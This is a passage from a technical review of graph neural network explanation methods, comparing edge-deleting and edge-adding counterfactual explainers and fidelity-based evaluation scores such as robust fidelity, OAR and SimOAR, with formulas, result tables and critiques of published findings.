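| PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| PGExplainer with alignment | 0.795 | 0.266 |

Plain PGExplainer scored slightly better on the biased network than on the clean one, which would have led a user to think that the biased network had learned the motifs. With alignment, the AUC fell far below chance, which means the explainer mostly selected edges of the base graph.

The result supports alignment, but 0.266 may exaggerate the bias. On clean test graphs the base graph carries no information about the label, so a network that used only the base graph would be right about a third of the time. This one was right 77% of the time, so it must still have used the motifs in many graphs. The low AUC may also result partly from the problem Yin and colleagues raised, since a base graph that affects the network's vectors also affects the alignment penalty. Even so, the experiment exposed a fault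 that AUC on an ordinary benchmark would have missed. Researchers could run the same test on CoGE, MixupExplainer, ProxyExplainer and STORE. For STORE, it would show directly whether the retrained copy preserves or removes the original network's bias.

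## Explanations that may add edges as well as remove them

Most explainers that look for a counterfactual, a similar graph that the network assigns to another class, only delete edges. This is a problem when the other class depends on a structure that the input lacks. In Tree-Cycles, for example, a node's label depends on whether it belongs to a cycle, and deleting edges can't put a node into a cycle. If a deletion changes a prediction from "tree" to "cycle", the network has made a mistake. Adding an edge between two tree nodes that are five steps apart, however, creates a real six-node cycle.

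In 2023, Chen and colleagues argued for D4Explainer, which can add edges, using an example from CF-GNNExplainer, which can only delete them. CF-GNNExplainer removed the edges between a tree node and its neighbours, and the network's prediction for that node changed to "cycle". Chen and colleagues attributed the change to the absence of such nodes from the network's training data.

### Deleting edges with CF-GNNExplainer

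Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, designed their method for node classification. It gives a trainable number to every edge close enough to affect the node's prediction, applies a sigmoid, and deletes the edge if the result is below 0.5. The network therefore never receives fractional edge weights, as it does in GNNExplainer. If $v$ is the node in its original surroundings and $\bar v$ the same node after the deletions, the loss to minimise is

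$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb 1\big[f(v)=f(\bar v)\big]\cdot \mathrm{NLL}\big(f(v),\bar v\big)+\beta\cdot(\text{number of edges removed})$$

NLL is the negative log-probability of the original class after the deletions. The minus sign makes the search lower that probability. The first term disappears once the prediction changes, and the second term then favours restoring edges. After up to 500 steps, the method returns the smallest set of deletions that changed the prediction, so the user does not have to choose its size.

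| Dataset | Nodes with a counterfactual | Average edges removed | Counterfactuals that remove only motif edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.09 | 94% |
| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.47 | 96% |
| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.39 | 96% |

Lucic and colleagues take the last column as confirmation that the counterfactuals are informative and not adversarial. But they computed it only for nodes that the network had originally placed in a motif. Deletion makes sense for those nodes, because removing one edge from a cycle breaks it. The problem is with tree nodes, which the column does not cover.

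One of their baselines removes all the edges around the explained node, leaving it isolated. On Tree-Cycles, this changed the prediction for 54% of nodes, none of which the network had originally placed in a motif. Since the dataset has only two classes, every change was from "tree" to "cycle", even though these nodes no longer had any edges. This is the kind of mistake that Chen and colleagues describe.

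### Adding edges with CLEAR

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CLEAR*, allowed the explainer to add edges and change node features. CLEAR is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder maps a graph $G$ and a desired class $Y^*$ to a distribution over vectors $Z$. Its decoder turns a sample of $Z$ into new node features and a probability for every possible edge, and sampling those edges gives the counterfactual $G^{c}$. Training minimises

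$$\mathbb E_Q\big[d(G,G^{c})+\alpha\,\ell(f(G^{c}),Y^*)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(Z\mid G,Y^*)\,\|\,P(Z\mid G,Y^*)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures how much the edges and features differ from the input, and $\ell$ is the loss for the desired class. The KL term keeps the encoder's distribution $Q$ close to a normal distribution $P$ whose mean and variance depend on the desired class. After training, CLEAR can explain a new graph without a new search, whereas CF-GNNExplainer runs a new search for every node.

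Ma and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to respect causal relations in the data. They give the example of a research team whose grant application failed. More collaboration normally improves a team's culture, so a counterfactual that adds collaborations between team members but leaves the culture unchanged describes an unlikely team. Data alone cannot determine which causal model is right, so CLEAR also uses an additional observed variable, such as a time index, to narrow the possibilities. This requires a suitable variable and the assumption that the components of $Z$ are independent given that variable.

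### How D4Explainer works

D4Explainer is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise that its designers have added to real examples. In this case the noise flips edges. At step $i$, each pair of nodes changes its state, from edge to no edge or the reverse, with probability $\beta_i$. After $t$ steps, the probability that a pair differs from the original graph is

$$\bar\beta_t=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-2\beta_i)$$

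This value rises from 0 towards 0.5, where nothing of the original graph remains. Nitrobenzene, for example, has 14 bonds among 91 pairs of atoms. With $\bar\beta_t=0.1$, it loses 1.4 bonds on average and gains 7.7 false ones, which leaves 20.3 edges. With $\bar\beta_t=0.5$, it becomes a random graph with about 45 edges. During training, Chen and colleagues draw $\bar\beta_t$ uniformly between 0 and 0.5 and apply the noise in a single step.

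A second neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy graph $G_t$, the original node features and the noise level. It returns a probability for every possible edge, and sampling from these probabilities gives a graph $\tilde G_0$. Two losses train the denoiser:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-2\bar\beta_t+\tfrac1T\Big)\log p_\theta(G_0\mid G_t),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{cf}}=-\mathbb E\,\log\big(1-f(\tilde G_0)_{\hat y}\big)$$

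The distribution loss trains the denoiser to recover the original graph $G_0$. The counterfactual loss trains it to produce a graph for which the explained network predicts the original class $\hat y$ with low probability. For a single graph, the counterfactual loss is 3.0 when that probability is 0.95 and 0.05 when it is 0.05. The total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{cf}}$, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.001 on Mutagenicity to 0.1 on Tree-Cycles.

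To explain a graph, the user adds noise to it, runs the denoiser once and samples the edges. The explanation is the list of edges that differ from the input. Repeating this with different noise gives alternative explanations, some of which break the original motif while others build the motif of another class.

The distribution loss measures plausibility less directly than its name suggests. It compares the output with one input graph, and it penalises a false bond equally whether or not that bond breaks a valency rule. The denoiser learns what typical graphs look like because, under heavy noise, it has to guess the missing edges from patterns in the training data. Under light noise it can do well by mostly copying its input. The weight in the loss falls from $1+1/T$ without noise to $1/T$ at $\bar\beta_t=0.5$, so the harder, noisier cases, from which the denoiser learns most about the data,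 count least, although Chen and colleagues write that their weighting gives these cases priority.

### The 2023 results

Chen and colleagues tested D4Explainer on four node-classification and four graph-classification datasets. The table gives counterfactual accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the prediction changed. As before, the figures are averaged over different limits, up to 30%, on the share of edges added or deleted.

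| Dataset | D4Explainer | CF-GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.251 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.917 | 0.812 | 0.260 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.905 | 0.537 | 0.337 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 0.623 | 0.328 | 0.138 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.912 | 0.302 | 0.404 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.765 | 0.797 | 0.192 |
| BBBP | 0.781 | 0.623 | 0.073 |
| NCI1 | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.288 |

D4Explainer was the best of ten methods on every dataset except Mutagenicity. Its largest lead over CF-GNNExplainer was on BA-3Motif, where CF-GNNExplainer did worse than random changes. The comparison with CF-GNNExplainer is somewhat unfair, because Lucic and colleagues built it for node classification and the last four datasets need an adapted version.

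Counterfactual accuracy also counts every changed prediction, including the network's mistakes, so the score on Tree-Cycles does not show how often D4Explainer completed a real cycle. The published examples include completed cycles, and D4Explainer's counterfactuals had lower MMDs than CF-GNNExplainer's on all four graph-classification datasets. Both findings make the network's mistakes a less likely explanation for D4Explainer's lead.

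Chen and colleagues also tested stability by randomly adding or removing up to 10% of the edges in a molecule, then checking how many of the most important edges in the explanation stayed the same. D4Explainer was the most stable method on BBBP. It did about as well as PGExplainer on Mutagenicity and about as well as Integrated Gradients on NCI1. The NCI1 result is hard to interpret above 5% noise, because only 65% of the altered molecules kept their original prediction, and a good explanation should change when the prediction does.

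Besides being limited to edges, D4Explainer needs a lot of memory and computing time on large graphs. The denoiser stores values for all $N^2$ pairs of nodes and multiplies matrices of that size, so its computing time grows with $N^3$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### A summary of the input as a guide

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Chen, He and colleagues, in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, presented ICExplainer, which extends the same design. They argue that D4Explainer does not always capture the distribution of varied graphs. Their method adds an encoder that compresses the original graph, before any noise, into a vector $Z$. The denoiser receives $Z$ along with the noisy graph. An extra term in the loss trains the encoder so that a decoder can rebuild the graph from $Z$, while keeping $Z$ close to a standard distribution.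 (The printed formula adds this term to a loss that training minimises, but the term is one to maximise, so anyone implementing the method should subtract it.)

| Dataset | D4Explainer: predictions changed | D4Explainer: edges changed | ICExplainer: predictions changed | ICExplainer: edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 90.5% | 10.7% | 97.5% | 6.7% |
| Tree-Grid | 88.3% | 27.3% | 93.5% | 8.1% |
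| BA-2Motifs | 78.9% | 20.0% | 93.7% | 10.7% |
| MUTAG | 68.4% | 10.4% | 84.3% | 4.9% |

ICExplainer changed more predictions with fewer edits on all four datasets, and the sum of its MMDs was the lowest of the six methods compared. CF², which only deletes edges and looks for those both necessary and sufficient for a prediction, changed 57.8% of predictions on Tree-Cycles and 76.0% on MUTAG. The comparison does not include CF-GNNExplainer or CLEAR.

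These are clear improvements, but they may not come from a better model of the data. The vector $Z$ summarises the graph that the denoiser has to reconstruct, so it makes the input easier to copy. Closer copies have fewer changed edges and a lower MMD, even if the denoiser has learned no more about which graphs are typical. Chen, He and colleagues varied the size of $Z$ and the type of encoder, and found that a small $Z$ was usually enough. A more informative test would replace $Z$ with a summary of a different graph from the same class.

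They also varied the weight of the loss that pushes the prediction to change. A larger weight should change more predictions, and it did on Tree-Cycles but not on BA-2Motifs. They suggest that too large a weight leads to drastic edits and that networks respond unreliably to the resulting graphs.

### Searching all possible edges by gradient

De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, added edges without a generator by modifying CF-GNNExplainer. The original method computes the altered adjacency matrix as $\hat A_{ij}=P_{ij}A_{ij}$, where $P$ is the mask. The derivative of $\hat A_{ij}$ with respect to $P_{ij}$ is $A_{ij}$, which is 0 for every missing edge, so gradient descent can never add one. Their method, XPlore, drops $A$ from the product and starts $P$ at the original adjacency matrix plus a little noise. Every pair of nodes then has a gradient, and the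 search can switch any edge on or off. XPlore can also multiply node features by trainable numbers.

On a version of Tree-Cycles in which each whole graph has a label, CF-GNNExplainer and CF² each changed 50.0% of predictions, RSGG-CE (a generator trained against a second network that tries to detect its output) changed 67.9%, and XPlore changed 100%. XPlore changed the most predictions, or tied for the most, on 17 of 18 datasets.

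On molecules, much of XPlore's gain came from rescaling node features. With edge changes alone, it changed 38.9% of predictions on BBBP, compared with 79.8% when it could also rescale features freely. On MUTAG, the figures were 45.7% and 67.6%. Unrestricted rescaling can produce feature values that no real atom has, so some of these counterfactuals may be less plausible than any that deletion would produce.

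XPlore has no term for the data distribution. De Sanctis and colleagues report that its counterfactuals are more similar to their inputs than those of competing methods that make a similar number of edits, but this again measures only closeness to the input. They acknowledge that out-of-distribution effects remain and that the method can break valency rules.

*ATEX-CF* uses techniques from adversarial attacks to find edges whose addition has a large effect, so its additions need a separate plausibility check. C2Explainer adds only edges from a larger graph that the user specifies in advance, according to *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026). That paper treats the restriction as a drawback, but the restriction also gives the user a simple way to rule out impossible edges.

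### Conflicting results for the same method

Published success rates for D4Explainer vary so much that no single study settles how well it works.

| Share of predictions changed by D4Explainer | Tree-Cycles | BBBP | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 (average over limits) | 0.917 | 0.781 | 0.765 |
| Chen, He and colleagues, 2026 | 0.905 | – | 0.684 |
| De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026 | 0.448 | 0.212 | 0.096 |
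| *A Comparative Study*, 2026 | 1.000 | 0.90 | – |

Some of the differences come from the tasks and datasets used. De Sanctis and colleagues classified whole graphs in Tree-Cycles, not nodes. They also used the original MUTAG, which has 188 molecules, whereas the 2023 paper used the larger set. Neither cause applies to BBBP, where the rates still range from 0.21 to 0.90.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' experiments, five different methods each changed only 21% to 25% of the predictions on BBBP, where 23.5% of the molecules belong to the smaller class. This similarity is suspicious because such rates would arise if the network assigned nearly every altered molecule to the larger class, regardless of how the explainer had altered it. Only molecules from the smaller class would then count as successes. The rates of about 50% on Tree-Cycles could have the same cause. A breakdown by class would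 show whether this happened.

*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* is the most useful of these sources because it did not introduce any of the explainers it tested. It found that D4Explainer was successful at changing predictions but made far more edits than necessary. On BA-2Motifs, D4Explainer changed 88% of predictions with an average of 36.7 edits, although the graphs have only 25.5 edges on average. An exhaustive search found that a single edit was enough for every graph. On BA-Shapes, D4Explainer made 34.9 edits where CF-GNNExplainer made about one, and practically every subset of D4Explainer's edits would also have changed the prediction.

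The node-level results on Tree-Cycles show a different trade-off:

| Tree-Cycles, node classification | Nodes with a counterfactual | Average drop in probability | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 38.7% | 0.984 | 1.00 |
| CF² | 35.2% | 0.954 | 4.65 |
| D4Explainer | 100% | 0.198 | 1.33 |

CF-GNNExplainer found counterfactuals for only a minority of nodes, but in those the probability of the original class fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. D4Explainer found counterfactuals for every node, with an average drop of only 0.198. With two classes, a drop of that size can change a prediction only if the original probability was below 0.7, so many of these counterfactuals must have left the two classes almost equally likely. D4Explainer's success on every node is therefore weak evidence that it built convincing cycles.

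The study also measured what share of the edits touched the ground-truth motif. On BA-4Motifs, a dataset with four motif classes, the share was 0.97 for the deletion-only CF² and 0.42 for D4Explainer. CF² also had the higher share on BA-2Motifs (0.59 to 0.44), but it changed fewer predictions on both datasets. No method was best on all the criteria.

D4Explainer was by far the slowest to train. It took 5.4 hours on BBBP, compared with about 10 minutes for CF² and 1.3 seconds for RSGG-CE. On a dataset of sentences represented as graphs, it took almost 31 hours. Each explanation then took 7 to 9 seconds in the graph-classification tests. Chen and colleagues had reported 0.03 seconds for D4Explainer on Mutagenicity, compared with 2.7 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. The two studies' times for D4Explainer may differ because they generated different numbers of candidates for each graph.

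### Patterns for a whole class

Class-level explanation methods have to construct a graph because they do not start from a particular input. They usually search for the graph $G$ that maximises $P_f(C\mid G)$, the network's probability for class $C$. Chen and colleagues describe two earlier methods, XGNN (2020) and GNNInterpreter (2022). XGNN uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that builds the graph one step at a time. GNNInterpreter learns the parameters of a probability distribution over explanation graphs.

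D4Explainer uses its denoiser for this task too, trained with the distribution loss alone. The sampling works as follows:

1. Choose a number of nodes and start from a random graph in which each pair has an edge with probability ½.
2. Run the denoiser and sample $K$ candidate graphs.
3. Run the explained network on the candidates and keep the one with the highest probability for class $C$.
4. Add noise to that graph, at a slightly lower level than before, and return to step 2.

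Chen and colleagues recommend at least 20 candidates and 50 rounds, so one pattern requires at least 1,000 evaluations by the explained network. For six-node patterns on Mutagenicity with 20 candidates, the average probability was 0.524 after 10 rounds and 0.832 after 100.

They compared the method with XGNN, averaging over 100 patterns for each setting. They report the density of the patterns, from which one can calculate the average number of edges:

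| Dataset and number of nodes | D4Explainer: probability | XGNN: probability | D4Explainer: edges | XGNN: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, 6 | 0.832 | 0.523 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Mutagenicity, 8 | 0.920 | 0.875 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| BA-3Motif, 5 | 0.997 | 0.632 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| BA-3Motif, 7 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Tree-Cycles, 6 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Tree-Cycles, 7 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 8.4 | 9.0 |

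D4Explainer's patterns usually have a higher probability and fewer edges. On Mutagenicity, the number of edges is more realistic. A chain of six atoms has five bonds, which matches D4Explainer's average, while a six-atom molecule with nearly ten bonds would be very unusual.

The result for five nodes on BA-3Motif is less reassuring. The smallest motif in that dataset is a cycle, and a five-node cycle has five edges, but the patterns average only 3.9. The network was almost certain of the class even though many of the patterns could not have contained a complete motif. It may have learned to recognise part of a motif, or it may respond unpredictably to such small graphs, since the training graphs have about 22 nodes. The probability does not distinguish between these two possibilities, and choosing the best of many candidates makes accidental high scores more likely.

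Training the denoiser on real graphs does not remove this problem, because a pattern of five to eight nodes is unlike a whole training graph whatever its edges are. The definition by Chen and colleagues also requires the pattern to be common in its class, which probability and density do not measure. Users can check how common it is by counting the training graphs of each class that contain it.

### When observed edges are enough

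Deletion-only explanations suit users who want to know which part of the input led to a prediction, because an added edge was not in the input. They are also easier to verify. If an explanation for a citation network lists three citations, a user can look up all three.

Allowing only deletions also keeps the search small. There are 91 ways to delete two bonds from nitrobenzene, but 4,095 ways to make two changes if bonds can also be added. A larger search is more likely to include a real counterfactual, but it also includes more graphs that mislead the network. CF-GNNExplainer needs no generator, so its users do not have to judge whether a second neural network has learned the data properly.

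None of this makes the altered graph as a whole plausible. Whether deleting edges can produce a plausible counterfactual depends on the original and target classes. Deletion can turn a cycle into a path, or the house motif of BA-2Motifs into a cycle, but it cannot reverse either change.

Additions are most useful where the data are incomplete. *A Comparative Study* gives the example of a network of known drug interactions, in which many pairs of drugs have never been tested together. Suppose a classifier predicts that drugs A and B are safe to combine. A counterfactual might show that the classifier would instead predict a raised risk of hypersensitivity if A also interacted with a third drug, C. That interaction is missing from the data but may exist, so a doctor whose patient already takes C would have a reason to investigate. Where all the edges are known, as with the bonds of a known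 molecule, an added edge describes a different object, and the explanation is useful only if that object could exist.

A reasonable procedure is to try deleting edges first and allow additions for class changes that deletion cannot produce, with domain rules to exclude impossible edges. Success rates should be reported separately for each direction of class change, because on a balanced set of trees and cycles, a method that always succeeds in one direction and never in the other has the same overall rate, 50%, as one that succeeds half the time in both.

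## Scoring an explanation by changing only part of the graph

Ordinary fidelity is computed from the network's outputs for the explanation subgraph alone and for the graph without it, both of which are usually far from the training data. A milder test averages the network's output over many random deletions of a few edges each, so every altered graph stays close to the original. Robust fidelity, OAR and its simplified version SimOAR, all from 2023, work this way. In their designers' own tests, they rank explanations much better than ordinary fidelity does. However, later tests have found networks for which deleting a few edges reveals almost nothing.

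### Robust fidelity

To test whether an explanation is necessary, Zheng and colleagues delete each of its edges with a small probability $\alpha_1$ instead of deleting them all. To test whether it is sufficient, they leave the explanation intact and keep each other edge with a high probability $\alpha_2$ instead of keeping none. Let $E_\alpha(S)$ be a random subset of the edges $S$ that includes each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. The two scores are

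$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-\mathbb E\,f\big(G_i-E_{\alpha_1}(G_i^{m})\big)_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-\mathbb E\,f\big(G_i^{m}+E_{\alpha_2}(G_i-G_i^{m})\big)_{y_i}\Big)$$

As with ordinary fidelity, a good explanation has a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻. Zheng and colleagues also report Fid⁺ minus Fid⁻. They estimate each expectation by averaging over $M$ random samples, with $M=50$ by default. All nodes stay in the graph, so a mean readout still averages over the same number of vectors.

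Setting $\alpha_1=1$ deletes the whole explanation, and setting $\alpha_2=0$ deletes everything else, so these values give ordinary fidelity. With $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$, every sample is the original graph, so the network never receives an unfamiliar input, but every explanation scores 0. Useful values lie in between, and Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$.

### Two bonds at a deletion rate of 10%

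The nitro group has two bonds. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, both survive in 0.9² = 81% of samples, one is missing in 18%, and both are missing in 1%. Suppose the network gives nitrobenzene a 0.95 probability of being a mutagen, 0.60 if one of the two bonds is missing, and 0.30 if both are. Then

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{0.1}=0.81\cdot 0+0.18\cdot 0.35+0.01\cdot 0.65\approx 0.07$$

Ordinary Fid⁺ would be 0.65. Even if the probability fell to zero whenever a bond was missing, the robust score would be only 0.19 × 0.95 = 0.18, so a score of 0.07 doesn't mean the nitro group is unimportant. The score is informative only when compared with that of another two-bond explanation of the same molecule.

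As with ordinary fidelity, scores are comparable only between explanations of equal size. At $\alpha_1=0.1$, an explanation with two edges has a 19% chance of losing at least one, compared with 47% for six edges and 88% for twenty.

The sufficiency score alters the graph more. Nitrobenzene has 12 bonds outside the nitro group, counting the one that joins it to the ring. With $\alpha_2=0.9$, all 12 remain in only 28% of samples. In the rest, at least two atoms have too few bonds, so the altered graph is still chemically impossible. Robust fidelity keeps altered graphs closer to the network's training data, but not all of them are plausible.

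The 81% figure also holds only if the software deletes both directions of a bond together. If it samples the four directed edges separately, the group stays intact in only 66% of samples, and many of the other samples contain a bond that carries messages in only one direction, which no molecule in the training data has. Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice between directed edges and whole bonds can change which of two edge rankings scores higher.

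### The assumptions behind the theorem

Zheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a better explainer gets a higher difference score. The conditions are restrictive:

- Each class has one motif, and a graph that contains exactly one of the motifs has that class as its label.
- The network agrees with the best possible classifier with probability $(1/(d+1))^{\delta}$, where $d$ is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph. With $\delta=0.1$, for example, the probability is 0.93 for one edge and 0.79 for ten.
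- The explainer returns either the exact motif, with probability $p$, or nothing. A better explainer is one with a higher $p$.
- In graphs with $n$ nodes, $\alpha_1=k/(2n^2)$ and $\alpha_2=1-k/(2n^2)$, where $k$ is smaller than the number of edges in the smallest motif. The result holds in the limit as $n$ and $k$ grow, with $k$ growing more slowly than $n$ and $\delta$ shrinking faster than $1/k$.
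- The best possible classifier makes few enough errors.

The second condition assumes that the network's reliability depends only on how many edges have changed, but it also depends on which edges they are, especially when a deletion splits the graph. The fourth condition is far from what is done in practice. For BA-2Motifs, with 25 nodes and a smallest motif of five edges, $k$ can be at most 4, which gives $\alpha_1=0.0032$, while Zheng and colleagues use a value about 30 times as large.

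The proof also has a gap, because it shows that a lower bound on the score rises with $p$ but does not establish that the score itself does. The support for robust fidelity therefore comes from experiments.

### A test on damaged motifs

Zheng and colleagues damaged the ground-truth motifs by removing a share $\beta_1$ of each motif's edges and adding a share $\beta_2$ of the other edges, with each share ranging from 0 to 0.9. For each combination, they drew ten damaged explanations and averaged their scores. They computed the rank correlation between each score and the edit distance, which is the number of edges by which an explanation differs from the true motif. More damage should lower Fid⁺ and raise Fid⁻, so the ideal correlations are −1 and +1.

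| Network and dataset | Fid⁺: ordinary | Fid⁺: robust | Fid⁻: ordinary | Fid⁻: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
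| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

For the GCN on MUTAG, ordinary Fid⁺ hardly distinguished good explanations from bad ones, while robust Fid⁺ ranked them perfectly. The exception is the GIN on Tree-Grid, where every fidelity score, robust or not, ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this node-classification task, but its test accuracy was 97%, higher than the GCN's 94%. The GIN may recognise grid nodes by something other than the complete grid. If so, the fidelity scores could accurately reflect how the network works, and the ground-truth motif would be the wrong standard for judging the explanations.

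The perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the test does not hold the size of the explanation constant. For a given $\beta_2$, removing more of the motif leaves a smaller explanation, which loses fewer edges at $\alpha_1=0.1$. The earlier edge-counting network, for example, predicts "house" only if a graph has at least 26 edges. Deleting any edge changes its prediction, so the complete house gets a robust Fid⁺ of 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47, and half the house gets 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27. The score falls with each motif edge removed, so it would correlate perfectly with edit distance even though this network cannot recognise a house. Replacing each removed motif edge with an edge from elsewhere would have avoided the problem.

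Size cannot explain everything, since the GIN on Tree-Grid went the other way. One example from MUTAG also suggests a real improvement. Zheng and colleagues compared the true motif of one molecule with a misleading explanation that differed from it by ten edits and contained no information about the label:

| Explanation | Fid⁺: ordinary | Fid⁻: ordinary | Fid⁺: robust | Fid⁻: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
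| True motif | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| Misleading explanation | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

The misleading explanation does better on both ordinary scores, by a wide margin on Fid⁻. The true motif does better on both robust scores, but only by 0.036 and 0.049. Its difference score is still negative (−0.211), which again shows that the value means little on its own.

### Naming the whole graph

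Zheng and colleagues acknowledge an inherent limitation of fidelity measures: the whole input graph gets the best possible scores when used as its own explanation. Fid⁻ is exactly 0 because nothing is left outside the explanation to delete, and deletions anywhere in the graph can raise Fid⁺. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* likewise warns that fidelity scores can favour explanations with redundant edges. Fixing the size of the explanation in advance prevents this.

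An explanation can also score badly because the graph has more than one sufficient part. In a molecule with two nitro groups, either group may be enough for the prediction "mutagen". An explanation that names only one group gets a good Fid⁻ but a poor Fid⁺, because the other group remains when the first is damaged. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness by the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is low if either is low. It proves that the smallest subgraph that guarantees a label can have zero faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to include every cause of the prediction. A user who wants only one sufficient reason should therefore report the two scores separately.

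### OAR: weighting the altered graphs

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, started from adversarial attacks. If an explanation contains everything relevant to a prediction, an attacker who may change only the rest of the graph should find it hard to change that prediction. The natural score would be the smallest number of changes that changes the prediction, but that number is difficult to compute and may not exist for a perfect explanation. Fang and colleagues therefore instead measured how much random changes outside the explanation affect the output, a score they call OOD-resistant adversarial robustness (OAR).

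OAR also tries to reduce the influence of implausible graphs. It uses a variational graph autoencoder, a network trained on the dataset to compress each node into a vector $z_i$ and then predict the edges from those vectors. The predicted probability of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $\sigma(z_i^{\top}z_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The reconstruction loss $L(G')=-\log p(A'\mid Z)$ is low if the autoencoder predicts the edges of the altered graph $G'$ well. The score is computed as follows:

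1. Keep the explanation fixed and delete a set number of other edges at random. (The definition also allows added edges, but the published algorithm only deletes them.)
2. Run the explained network on the altered graph and record the probability of the originally predicted class $c$.
3. Compute the autoencoder's reconstruction loss for the same graph.
4. Repeat, then average the probabilities, giving more weight to graphs with a lower loss:

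$$w_i=\frac{1/L(G'_i)}{\sum_j 1/L(G'_j)},\qquad \mathrm{OAR}=\sum_i w_i\,f(G'_i)_c$$

Suppose three altered graphs have losses of 20, 25 and 100, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is 0.78, whereas the plain average is 0.60. The closer the score is to the original probability, the better the explanation.

Fang and colleagues call the weight an "OOD score", but a high value means that the graph is in-distribution. In their examples, molecules with a broken carbon ring got low values.

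Reconstruction loss grows with the number of node pairs, but OAR compares only altered versions of one graph. These all have the same nodes, so size does not distort the weights, which is an advantage over using likelihood to check a single fragment. However, the weights are only relative. They add up to 1 even if every altered graph is implausible, and the score does not show when this happens. A low loss is also weaker evidence of plausibility than a high probability under a density model, since an autoencoder may reconstruct a simple but unfamiliar graph well.

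### SimOAR: limiting the number of changes

Training the autoencoder took 93.7% of OAR's total running time on MNIST superpixels. Fang and colleagues also noticed that the loss depended mostly on how many edges they had changed, and that graphs with equally many changes had similar losses. SimOAR therefore drops the autoencoder, limits the deletions to a small share $R$ of the graph's edges, and takes the plain average:

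$$\mathrm{SimOAR}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f(G'_i)_c$$

SimOAR is nearly the same test as robust Fid⁻. In nitrobenzene, $R=0.1$ means deleting one of the 12 bonds outside the nitro group (10% of 14, rounded), which corresponds to $\alpha_2\approx0.92$. The main differences are that SimOAR deletes a fixed number of edges and reports the average probability instead of the drop. Like Fid⁻, it tests only sufficiency and gives the whole graph a perfect score.

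The reason for dropping the autoencoder does not fit the published results very well. If graphs with the same number of changes have similar losses, OAR's weights are almost equal, and OAR and SimOAR should give about the same score. But for the gradient-based explainer SA on Mutagenicity, OAR gave 52.1 and SimOAR 75.5 (out of 100). Either the weights matter more than Fang and colleagues suggest, or the two methods ran with different limits on the changes.

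They nevertheless recommend SimOAR over OAR because SimOAR's limit on the number of deletions is easy to understand, whereas OAR's autoencoder is a second network that nobody can inspect.

### Agreement with recall

Fang and colleagues tested the scores on explanations from six explainers. They used recall, the share of the ground-truth motif's edges that an explanation contains, as the standard. For each dataset, they ranked the explainers by average recall and by each score, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. They also tested ordinary removal, which scores an explanation by the network's output on the explanation alone, and DSE, an earlier score that generates a new graph around each explanation.

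| Score | BA-3Motif | Trees with three motifs | MNIST superpixels | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DSE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The paper calls these values Kendall correlations, but they match the share of explainer pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. Six explainers form 15 pairs, and 0.73 corresponds to 11 of them. The conventional Kendall coefficient subtracts the pairs in the opposite order, which would give (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Random rankings would average 0.5 on the paper's scale, not 0. Ordinary removal is therefore only moderately better than chance on three datasets and worse than chance on MNIST superpixels.

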